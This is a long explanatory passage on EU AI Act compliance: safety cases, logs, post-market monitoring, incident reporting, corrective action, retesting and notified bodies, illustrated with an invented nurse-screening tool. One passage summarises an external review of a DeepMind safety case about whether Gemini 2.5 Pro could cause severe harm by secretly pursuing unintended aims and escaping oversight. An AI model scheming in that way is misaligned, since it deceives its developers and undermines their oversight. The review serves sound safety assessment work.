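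> On 3 March we set two criteria for the false-rejection rate among qualified applicants. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval must be at most 5% overall and at most 7% in each group named in the test plan. On 20 May we tested version 1.4. It falsely rejected 80 of 2,000 qualified applicants (4.0%, interval 3.2% to 4.95%), which meets the overall criterion with almost no margin. Among those trained abroad, it falsely rejected 9 of 150 (6.0%, interval 3.2% to 11.0%), so we have not shown that it meets the criterion for this group. To show this at the same observed rate, we would need about 2,500 cases. Until we have settled this, a recruiter must review every rejection of an applicant who trained abroad. In our oversight experiment, recruiters caught 90% of wrong rejections. If they do as well with this group, review would reduce even an 11% rate to about 1%, but we have not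 yet tested whether they do.

The last paragraph of this entry is a small assurance case. It contains a claim (about 1% after review), evidence (the experiment), an argument and an assumption. Because the assumption is stated, an assessor can see where to object. They might reject it because recruiters who don't recognise foreign diplomas may miss exactly these mistakes.

None of these methods can determine whether 5% was the right limit. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's framework to AI and concludes that practitioners have to propose thresholds themselves, based on the system and its risks. Since general standards are unlikely to set these limits either, Bisconti and Galisai suggest separate standards for each sector.

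### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A provider normally wants to release its product, so it may start from the conclusion that the system complies and then look for reasons to support it. Safety cases have been written this way before, with fatal results. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, says the original manufacturers wrote it for several hundred thousand pounds without involving the crews or engineers who worked with the aircraft. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the plane.

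Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to give "the answer which the customer or designer wants". They were written to argue that the equipment was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. He calls the result "paper safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised a related concern about AI and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that bad ones are open to this criticism.

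The danger is at least as great under the AI Act, because the company that sells the system usually also writes the argument for it. For military aircraft, Haddon-Cave recommended taking that task away from industry. He still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would not start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's defence ministry and others considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have achieved little without changes to how people write and review the arguments.

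**Fixing the criteria in advance** reduces the temptation to choose ones that the system passes. If the nursing company had left the meaning of "at most" open until it saw the results, it could have compared only the observed rates of 4.0% and 6.0% with the limits and declared two passes. The choice of formula can also change the result. With 82 wrong rejections in 2,000, a simpler and very common formula would have put the upper end of the interval at 4.97%, a pass, while the Wilson formula would have put it at 5.06%. The company should therefore record the formula, the groups, the sample size and the consequences of an unclear result in advance, along with the limits. Someone else still needs to check that the limits aren't too generous.

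**Recording the evidence against the claim** makes inconvenient facts harder to forget. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to include the search for defeaters and a record of how its writers dealt with each one. Some doubts will always remain, but the writers should know about them and deliberately decide to accept them. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false. A colleague at the nursing company might try to prove that the tool rejects more than 5% of qualified nurses, and would soon ask about the recruiters' labels.

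Even a list of doubts can be just for show. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of defeaters (doubts about an argument) that merely inflate confidence, and proposes recording the reasons, assumptions and possible impact for each one. The record matters most when the provider dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can then check why. AI now makes doubts easy to produce. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 that AI generated for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One useful defeater was that the cruise control relied on a radar and machine-learning system whose inner workings nobody had analysed. But a provider could also generate many weak doubts and answer them all to look thorough.

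Independent challenge is the strongest remedy, because outsiders have less reason to want a particular answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such challenge. It reviews a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They listed defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and wrote three counter-cases.

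The reviewers found that the safety case never defined "severe harm". It also assumed that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm, because ordinary oversight stops most people from doing so. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release, though nobody had hidden anything. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the developer's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in actual use. The nursing company faces the same difficulty in inferring from its 2,000 test cases how its system will perform on the nurses who apply next year.

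The review is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Bloomfield helped invent the method it used. The reviewers also had little contact with Google DeepMind, which might have answered some of their objections. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit, and that openness made detailed criticism possible.

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four months of full-time work. A start-up could hardly afford that for every release. For a narrow tool like the one for nursing jobs, a statistician and a recruiter who did not help build it might find the most serious weaknesses much faster, if the company let them see the labels and the failed tests.

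## Which records connect the system in use with its evaluations and past corrections?

A test report describes one version of a system at one point in time. Suppose a nurse learns in 2029 that a hospital's screening tool rejected her job application the year before, and she complains to an authority. The authority has to find out which version handled her application, how that version performed in its tests, whether anyone has since found a fault in it, and what the company did about any fault. The AI Act requires most of the records that would answer these questions, but it doesn't require a common identifier linking them.

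The table compares the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, with what a careful provider would add:

| Record | What the Act requires | What good practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version, and how it relates to earlier ones (Annex IV, point 1) | One identifier for the exact model and settings |
| Test report | A date and a signature (Annex IV, point 2) | The identifier of the version tested |
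| Logs | Automatic recording, and storage for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The identifier in every entry |
| Monitoring results | A plan, and the collection and analysis of data (Article 72) | A sample size, and results that trigger action |
| Incident report | A report to the authority by a fixed deadline (Article 73) | The reasons whenever the provider decides not to report |
| Corrective action | Immediate correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall (Article 20) | The cause of the fault |
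| Retest | Test reports for planned changes (Annex IV, point 2), and an up-to-date file (Article 11) | New test data and the original pass mark |
| History of changes | A description of relevant changes (Annex IV, point 6) | The finding that led to each change |

The invented tool that screens applications for nursing jobs in Finland can show how these records fit together once hospitals are using it.

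### The version, its test report and the logs

Both the declaration of conformity and the entry in the EU database must contain a reference that makes the system traceable. The name "NurseScreen" might satisfy this rule, but it would be little help in tracing a fault if the company had sold five versions. Even a version number may be too coarse, because two hospitals using the same software will get different results if one rejects everyone who scores below 60 and the other everyone below 70. The company should give a separate identifier to each combination of model, cut-off score and other settings that it has tested.

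> Version N-1.4, with a cut-off score of 60, was released on 12 June 2028. The criteria were set on 3 March 2028. Test report T-1, dated 20 May 2028, records that 4.0% of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected.

Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act lists what the logs must contain at a minimum: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the logs only have to cover events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring, and to the deployer's supervision. The maker of the nursing tool therefore has to decide which events are relevant. The Act doesn't expressly require it to log the system's version, but without the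 version nobody can match a rejection to a test report.

> 14 November 2028, 09:12. Version N-1.4, hospital 3, application 20417. Score 48, rejected. No recruiter opened the application.

The last sentence of this entry helps check human oversight. Recruiters caught 90% of wrong rejections in the company's experiment before release, but they can't catch any in applications they never open. If the logs show that recruiters open few rejected applications, the experiment is a poor guide to how many wrong rejections they catch in the hospitals.

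### Monitoring after release

The log shows that the tool rejected application 20417 but not whether the applicant was qualified. To find wrong rejections, the company needs people to judge the applications again.

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, so that the provider can check whether the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which might include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

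Suppose four hospitals give the company a random sample of all the applications they received in the autumn. Two recruiters judge the sampled applications without seeing the tool's decisions and agree that 1,000 of the applicants were qualified.

> **Monitoring report M-1, 8 January 2029.** Version N-1.4 wrongly rejected 70 of 1,000 qualified applicants (7.0%, 95% interval 5.6% to 8.8%), which is above the 5% limit. It wrongly rejected 34 of the 120 applicants whose specialist diploma has the new title introduced in May 2028 (28%), and 36 of the other 880 (4.1%).

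The whole interval lies above 5%, so an unlucky sample is an unlikely explanation. The breakdown also suggests the cause. Nursing schools renamed a diploma shortly before the release, and the new title did not appear in the model's training data. Nobody had altered the software, but the applications had changed, so the test report from May was no longer a good guide to the tool's performance.

The company might have missed the problem with a smaller sample. With 14 wrong rejections among 200 qualified applicants, the rate would still have been 7.0%, but the interval would have been 4.2% to 11.4%, which includes 5%. The formula that the company used to plan its first test also gives the sample size needed to raise the lower end of the interval to 5%. At an observed rate of 7%, this is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 460 qualified applicants.

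The company should also decide in advance what result will make it act. Investigating every small rise would waste time on chance fluctuations, but if the company waits until the whole interval is above the limit, it may go on rejecting good nurses for months. It would also be odd to make hospitals prove that the rate is above 5% when the company had to show before release that it was below 5%. A reasonable plan might require an investigation once the observed rate exceeds 5% and a correction once the lower end of the interval does.

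Such decisions belong in the post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and must therefore exist before release. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template listing the plan's required elements by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and removed that requirement. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to tools like this.

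According to its preamble, the amendment gives providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is a good reason not to prescribe the plan's layout or who does the work. It is a weaker reason to drop the list of required elements, because any provider can state how many cases it will check, how often, and what result will trigger action. Without the list, two makers of similar tools may write plans that an authority can hardly compare.

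Until the guidance appears, companies can use the non-binding guides from the Spanish agency, AESIA. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, these include 38 pages on monitoring and 25 on incident reporting. When AESIA published the guides, it said it would update them once the EU had approved the amendment.

### Reporting a serious incident

After a finding like M-1, the provider has to ask whether there has been a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

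- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or that this is reasonably likely. The Act also sets outer limits, counted from the day on which the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

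| Kind of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The nursing tool's wrong rejections may breach fundamental rights rules, even though the tool hasn't injured anyone. Most people with the new diploma are recent graduates under 30, and EU employment law restricts practices that put one age group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally. The company can report before settling the legal question, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one.

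> This incomplete incident report (I-1, 19 January 2029) concerns possible age discrimination against applicants with the new diploma. It relates to version N-1.4 and monitoring report M-1. Hospital 3 received a complaint from a rejected applicant on 20 December, and we became aware of the incident on 8 January. We have kept an unaltered copy of version N-1.4.

The second date could matter because, if the deadline runs from the complaint, it passed on 4 January, before the company finished its monitoring report. The hospital had its own duty to inform the company immediately once it identified a serious incident, but a single complaint may not have been enough to identify one. The company should record both dates, even though the earlier one is inconvenient.

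The unaltered copy helps the company comply with another rule. Until the company has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 18 doesn't list old software versions among the things a provider must keep for ten years, so if a company overwrites the old model with the new one, investigators may have only a description of the system that caused the harm.

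Providers normally report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. Providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office instead. For medical devices, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights rules, because device law already has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths.

### Correcting the fault

If a provider has "reason to consider" that its system doesn't comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its representative in the EU. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authority.

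The nursing company used the 5% limit to show that its accuracy was appropriate, and Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life. Even though the company set that limit itself and the Act never mentions it, the company could hardly call 7% acceptable now without explaining why it rejected that figure before release. If it has a good reason to raise the limit, it should record the reason and the date, because otherwise the new limit will look like an excuse.

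Article 20 doesn't expressly require the provider to check later whether the correction worked. Makers of medical devices have a more complete procedure, known as **corrective and preventive action**, or CAPA. ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in the device industry, distinguishes repairing a faulty product from removing the cause of the fault. It also requires manufacturers to look for causes of faults that have not yet occurred. Applied to the nursing tool, the procedure would go roughly like this:

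1. **Review the problem.** The company gathers the monitoring report, complaints and logs, and estimates how many people the fault affects.
2. **Contain it.** Recruiters review every rejected applicant with the new diploma while the company works on a solution.
3. **Find the cause.** The model doesn't recognise the new title. The company also asks why nobody noticed earlier, and finds that no employee was responsible for following changes in nursing qualifications.
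4. **Remove the cause.** The company retrains the model on applications with the new title and gives an employee that responsibility.
5. **Check for side effects.** It tests whether the new version has become worse for other applicants.
6. **Check that the correction worked.** Some months later, it looks at applications from real use again.
7. **Prevent similar faults.** It checks whether its tool for midwives has the same weakness, even though nobody has complained about it.

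The third step is easy to do badly. Retraining the model would solve this problem, but unless the company also changed its procedures, the next renamed diploma would cause the same fault. The AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring mentions both corrective and preventive action, but Article 20 covers only corrective action, and neither appears by name among the procedures listed in Article 17. The nursing company could adopt the device procedure voluntarily at little extra cost.

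A company may have a procedure and not follow it. For years, inadequate CAPA procedures have been among the most common faults that US inspectors find at device manufacturers. An assessor should therefore read a few completed cases and check whether the same fault came back.

> Corrective action C-1 was opened on 9 January 2029 after M-1. The problem arose because version N-1.4 does not recognise the new diploma title and no employee was following changes in qualifications. Until the new version is released, recruiters review all rejected applicants with this diploma. A check on real applications is due in June 2029.

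### The retest and the history of changes

The company retrains the model. To keep the test independent, it then tests the model on 2,000 qualified applicants whose applications it did not use for the monitoring report or the retraining.

> Test report T-2, dated 16 February 2029, covers version N-1.5. This version wrongly rejected 76 of 2,000 qualified applicants (3.8%, interval 3.0% to 4.7%), which meets the overall criterion of 3 March 2028. Of 240 with the new diploma, it wrongly rejected 8 (3.3%, interval 1.7% to 6.4%), which meets the 7% limit for groups. This was the second attempt, and report T-2a describes the first, which failed.

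The retraining appears to have repaired the tool but not improved it beyond its first release, since the difference between 4.0% and 3.8% could easily be chance. The separate result for the new diploma is essential because version N-1.5 could have wrongly rejected 60 of the 240 applicants who held it, a quarter of them, and still met the overall limit if it had wrongly rejected no more than 20 of the other 1,760.

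> History of changes, 20 February 2029. Version N-1.5 replaces N-1.4. Reason: M-1. Incident: I-1. Cause and correction: C-1. Test: T-2. We have updated the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

An authority that starts with the nurse's log entry can now follow the identifiers to the test before release, the discovery of the fault, its cause and the test of the repair. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes, but the provider could satisfy this with "February 2029: improved model". That entry would be true, but it would omit the reason for the change, which was that the old model had rejected qualified people.

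### Substantial modifications and planned changes

Releasing version N-1.5 may also require a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires one after a **substantial modification**, which is a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with Section 2 or alters the intended purpose. For example, if the company started selling its nurse-hiring tool for hiring surgeons, it would need a new assessment even if the tool had worked well for nurses.

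Retraining is harder to classify. Recital 128 of the Act's preamble refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. AESIA (2025) uses the same wording and examples in its guide to conformity assessment. The company could argue that it has restored compliance and that the Act means only changes for the worse, but "may affect" seems broader than that. Retraining can make a model worse as well as better, so on that reading a provider would have to treat most unplanned retraining as substantial.

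For the nursing tool, the company decides this itself, and a new assessment would again be internal, requiring staff time but no notified body's fee. For a biometric system with a notified body's certificate, the provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This safeguard is sensible because a provider in a hurry to release an update has a reason to call it minor.

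A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The nursing tool doesn't learn by itself, but the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so a company that retrains its model by hand should also be able to avoid reassessment this way. US regulators accept similar plans for medical devices.

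Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes, their effect on performance and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. "We will update the model as needed" would not be enough. A better entry might read:

> We may retrain the model on new applications up to four times a year. The purpose, the kinds of input and the cut-off score will stay the same. Before each release, the new version must meet the criteria of 3 March 2028 on at least 2,000 qualified applicants whose data we have not used before. If it fails, we will not release it, and we will review separately whether the old version may stay in use.

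The last clause covers cases where keeping the old version is unsafe because that version doesn't work, as happened in January 2029. The instructions for use must also describe planned changes, so that a hospital knows its tool may change.

The rules can discourage repairs to older systems. A tool first sold before December 2027 needs no conformity assessment unless its design changes significantly, so its provider may hesitate to correct a fault if the correction could make the whole Act apply to it. Retraining on a few new diplomas might not count as a change of design, but the amendment doesn't define the term, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave the tool unchanged.

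### When a supplier changes the model

If the nursing tool uses another company's general-purpose model to extract work experience from CVs, an update to that model may change how the tool scores applicants while the tool's version number stays the same. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't specify who makes the change, so the supplier's update could require a new conformity assessment even if the provider didn't notice it.

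Article 25 doesn't expressly require the written agreement between provider and supplier to cover notice of updates, so the provider should negotiate for a fixed version of the model and advance notice before the supplier retires it. The provider can also run the same few hundred test applications through the tool every day and investigate if the scores change. This would reveal many unannounced updates, but not whether the new scores are better or worse.

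It is doubtful whether a provider can plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. The provider can describe the test that any new model must pass, but Annex IV also requires details of the changed performance, which nobody knows in advance. A plan limited to minor updates of the same model would probably be easier to defend than one that allowed a switch to any future model.

### When is a changed system still the same system?

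Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act depends on judging whether a system remains the same after it changes, because evidence about a system can support its later use only if it is still the same system in the relevant sense.

On his account, a system stays the same over time if it keeps the same function, such as screening job applications, and the same "trustworthiness profile" and "trustworthiness level". The profile is the set of requirements the system must meet to work properly, including accuracy, fairness and the ability to explain its output. The level is a combined measure of how well it meets them.

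Ferrario illustrates this with a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. But doctors find the explanations have become useless for talking to families, and some no longer trust the system. Ferrario concludes that, unless the provider had planned for these changes, the system is no longer the same, because the new constraints and explanations altered its trustworthiness profile.

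The Act would probably lead to the same result, because the changes could affect transparency and human oversight even if accuracy did not decline. The example is a good argument against monitoring accuracy alone. Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's responsibilities, probably without having the original test data or a complete history of changes.

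Ferrario's theory and the Act lead to different conclusions about the nursing tool. Between May 2028 and January 2029, its rate of wrong rejections rose from 4.0% to 7.0% although nobody had changed the software. For Ferrario, a lasting decline in performance could mean that it was no longer the same system and needed a new conformity assessment. Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a change to the system, so the company only has to take corrective action. Ferrario's view fits the evidence better in one respect, because the May 2028 test report described the retrained tool in February more accurately than the unchanged tool in January.

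Ferrario's proposal to combine all the requirements in one score is less convincing, because the Act requires compliance with every article in Section 2. A company can't make up for rejecting more nurses who are qualified by explaining the rejections better. Ferrario worries that monitoring each requirement separately would cause too many false alarms, and he would accept a temporary decline in one if the others remained high. But he also suggests dividing the score into broad levels so that small fluctuations don't count, and a provider could use such levels for each requirement separately. His paper is conceptual, and he hasn't tested the method on a real system.

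Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, and finds no criterion for this in the Act. If one of twelve hospitals finds a fault, the provider and the authority need to know whether the other eleven have it too. His checklist for comparing copies includes the version and configuration, current results, past incidents and the conditions for checking again. It also covers which evidence from one copy may be used for another. A provider could add these items to its records immediately, whether or not it accepts his philosophical argument.

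The law treats a change as either substantial or not, but a change can invalidate some evidence and leave the rest usable. When the nursing company releases version N-1.5, it can no longer rely on the old accuracy test. The experiment with recruiters may still be useful if they see the same screen, unless the new version makes mistakes that are harder to spot. The company never showed that version N-1.4 met the limit for nurses who trained abroad, and a good overall result for N-1.5 doesn't show that the new version meets it. The company should recheck each piece of its old evidence after every change, even if it had planned the change and needs no new conformity assessment.

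### What the records miss

Deployers will hold many of the logs. If a hospital runs the tool on its own computers, the hospital must keep the logs, and the provider has to keep only those under its own control. Deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider "where relevant", but the Act doesn't give providers a general right to deployers' logs. The company should therefore agree with each hospital before the sale which data it will receive and how often. Providers of police systems have a larger gap in their data, because their monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data.

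The minimum storage period of six months can also be too short. A hospital that deletes logs after exactly six months will have none from before 8 July 2028 when the company reports the fault on 8 January 2029. The tool had been in use since 12 June, when many new graduates were applying, so the hospital may no longer be able to identify the applicants it rejected before 8 July. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority could argue that hiring tools need longer storage. The period should at least cover the time between two monitoring reports and the time applicants have to bring a claim.

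Storing logs for longer reduces applicants' privacy, because the logs show who applied for which job and failed. Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep such information, and those limits override the six-month minimum. The hospital could replace names with codes, store the key separately and delete most entries on schedule, except those that might be needed for an investigation. The company can keep totals, such as 34 wrong rejections among 120 applicants, for much longer than the applications themselves.

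Checks for ethnic or disability bias are even harder. Since the July 2026 amendment, deployers of high-risk systems may also use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under the same conditions as providers. One condition is that they can't give other parties access to the data. A hospital could therefore find that the tool disadvantages disabled applicants but be unable to send the company the individual records that show this. It could probably send totals if nobody could be identified from them, but the company might need the individual cases to find the cause.

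Some harms can't be seen in any one log. A nurse who hears that the tool rejects people like her may never apply. Another may be rejected by six hospitals that all use the same tool and so lose access to most jobs in her region, but each hospital's log will show only one ordinary rejection. To find such cases, the company would need other sources, such as surveys of nurses, complaints, or employment statistics to compare with its results. Article 72 allows it to use such sources but doesn't clearly require it to look for them.

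The people affected may not hear about a fault even after the company has found it. Employers must tell applicants that they use a high-risk system to help decide about them, but Article 20 doesn't require anyone to tell the rejected nurses that the system was faulty. The company has to inform the hospitals, which could then invite these nurses to apply again. To check that this happens, the company can ask each hospital how many applicants it contacted and add the answers to C-1 before closing the case.

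## Who checks the evidence, and what can they demand?

For most high-risk AI systems, including the nursing tool, nobody outside the company has to examine the test evidence before release. Notified bodies do examine it before release for many biometric systems and regulated products. Public authorities mostly get involved after release, when they can demand the file, run tests and order a company to correct or withdraw its system.

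### Internal control

The provider makes all three checks in Annex VI itself:

1. **Quality management.** It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. **The file.** It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Section 2.
3. **Practice.** It verifies that its design and development process and its post-market monitoring match what the documentation describes.

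The third check is the hardest to do by reading the file alone. Suppose the nursing company's file records that two recruiters judged every applicant independently. A colleague might learn only by talking to the recruiters that the second could see the first one's answers, which would make their judgements weaker evidence than the file suggests.

Annex VI doesn't specify who should make these checks or require a written report on them, so the people who built the tool could review their own work in an afternoon. A careful company would give the job to someone else and record what that person read, whom they spoke to and what they found.

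Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires this assessment only once. The provider must keep monitoring its system after release, but under internal control no assessor comes back to check that it does.

If the provider is based outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU must also verify that the file exists and that the provider has carried out an appropriate conformity assessment procedure. An importer must check much the same, and may not sell a system it has sufficient reason to think breaks the rules. Neither has to judge whether the tests were any good. Distributors check even less, mainly the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions.

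### Assessment by a notified body

Take an invented face-recognition system that helps casinos turn away people who have asked to be kept out because they are addicted to gambling. If it misses someone, an addict gets in. If it makes a false match, staff turn away a stranger. As long as there are no harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements in Section 2, its provider must use a notified body. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the procedure in Annex VII runs roughly as follows:

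1. **Application.** The provider submits its quality management documents and the technical documentation for each system they cover. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.
2. **Quality management.** The notified body decides whether the provider's procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. **The file.** It examines the technical documentation, for which the provider lodges a separate application. Where relevant, and as far as the task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
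4. **More evidence.** It may require further evidence or further tests, for example in the dim light of a casino. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
5. **The model.** If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training).
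6. **Decision.** It issues a certificate, possibly with conditions, or refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
7. **Surveillance.** It audits the provider periodically, may visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run more tests on certified systems.

The fourth step matters most when no standard prescribes the test. The notified body must be satisfied with the provider's chosen method, even if the provider followed it. If it isn't satisfied, it can assess the system's performance itself.

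A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and the notified body can extend it only after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. Providers can appeal the notified body's decisions.

If one notified body turns a provider down, the provider can apply to another. But notified bodies must tell each other which certificates they have refused, so the second one will know about the first refusal. This makes it harder to find a lenient assessor, although the provider still chooses the notified body and pays for its work.

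When the police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. That will be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. This removes the commercial relationship between the provider and its assessor, but if the system later causes harm, the authority may have to find fault with something it approved itself.

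### Who may act as a notified body

A conformity assessment body applies to the notifying authority of its own country. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it must not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. It must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, and it needs permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and legal requirements. It may subcontract part of an assessment if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the result.

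If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it isn't.

Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a list of codes to the Act, in a new Annex XIV, to define this scope:

| Codes | Number | What they identify |
|---|---|---|
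| AIP | 11 | The product law that applies, such as the one on toys or medical devices |
| AIB | 3 | The kind of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition |
| AIH | 8 | The technology, such as machine learning on images, generative AI or expert systems |

To assess the casino system, a notified body would need codes AIB 0201 (remote identification) and probably AIH 0204 (image and video). Two other codes are very broad. One covers all generative AI, and the other covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". A body that has only assessed a program that drafts medical letters could hold the same technology code as one that assesses image generators, so the code alone is weak evidence that a body has experience with a particular kind of system.

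Notified bodies under the older product laws may assess the AI requirements in the products they already cover before they have a designation under the AI Act. This is allowed only if the authorities, when notifying them under the product law, checked their independence and competence against the Act's own criteria, which include knowledge of AI. A body that has inspected pressure vessels since 2015 may never have had its knowledge of AI checked, so on a strict reading it couldn't assess the AI requirements without a designation under the Act.

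The dates are also a problem. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and the amendment's preamble describes their temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. The requirements for Annex I products do not apply until 2 August 2028, so if the power ends after 18 months, it will lapse half a year before anyone has to use it. But the article itself sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that has applied in time could argue that it may continue while it waits for a decision. The Commission should settle this well before 2028, because manufacturers need to know whose certificates will count.

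### AI inside regulated products

For a product covered by a law in Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer follows the procedure in that law, and the requirements in Section 2 become part of the procedure. A notified body that assesses a melanoma program as a medical device therefore also has to consider the program's training data and human oversight.

Jacobs and colleagues doubt that this works. They matched the procedures in the older laws with the product categories that may use them and found that every module of the EU's 2008 framework applies to some product. Module H1, the closest to Annex VII, is available only for lifts and cableways. Legislators set the procedures in most of the older laws without considering that AI might perform a safety function.

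They object that a procedure designed to find bad welds may omit two checks that AI systems need. A system may be too opaque for anyone to predict its behaviour from an inspection, so an assessor also needs to check how its maker deals with unexpected behaviour. The system also needs to be reassessed once it is in use, because it may get worse, for example if its own output influences the data it later learns from.

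The amendment answered much of this criticism, after a proposal that would have solved one problem and created another:

| Version of Article 43(3) | Direct examination of the AI system | Audit of quality management |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act (2024) | Required | Only if the product law required it |
| Commission proposal (2025) | Only if the product law required it | Required |
| Adopted amendment (July 2026) | Required | Required, with periodic audits afterwards |

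Jacobs and colleagues had warned that the Commission's version would let some manufacturers pass conformity assessment with only an audit of their organisation. The adopted text avoids this by applying the steps of Annex VII on quality management, access to data, further tests, access to the model and surveillance.

The list leaves out point 4.7 of Annex VII, under which the notified body decides whether a planned change needs a new assessment. Many product laws have their own rules on changes, but these were written for physical changes, such as a different valve or a thicker cable, and may not address a retrained model. The included steps also assume that there is a notified body. A toy maker that follows standards for both the toy and its AI may assess the toy itself, but the Act doesn't specify who then audits its quality management. Presumably the toy maker does, in which case the audit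 isn't independent.

Jacobs and colleagues are more positive about the assessors. They examined the accreditation standards that Europe's accreditation authorities recommend for each procedure and found them generally suitable for AI, because the standards require competence in judging both products and organisations. Their employer accredits such assessors, so they know these standards well but have a stake in the finding. The standards also only describe the competence a body should have, so a body may still lack people who understand biased training data if there are too few to hire.

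### Systems under the AI Office

The amendment makes the AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of the systems it supervises, such as those built on the provider's own general-purpose model. Most of these systems either are not high-risk or go through internal control, so the new task will probably concern biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition product from a large model developer.

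Notified bodies, rather than the AI Office, will usually do the testing. Article 75(1e) requires the Commission to entrust it to them, and they act on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays them directly. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

This arrangement is better than the ordinary one, in which a provider may choose any notified body, because an assessor that depends on the Commission for future work has less reason to please the company it is assessing. There seems to be little reason to deny the casino system the same protection merely because its maker built it on someone else's model.

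### What authorities can demand after release

Under Article 21, an authority can send any provider of a high-risk system a reasoned request for all the information and documents needed to demonstrate conformity. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first. It can also ask for the automatic logs, as far as the provider controls them. Article 74 adds access to the data and, as a last resort, to the source code. The Act gives notified bodies and national authorities slightly different rights:

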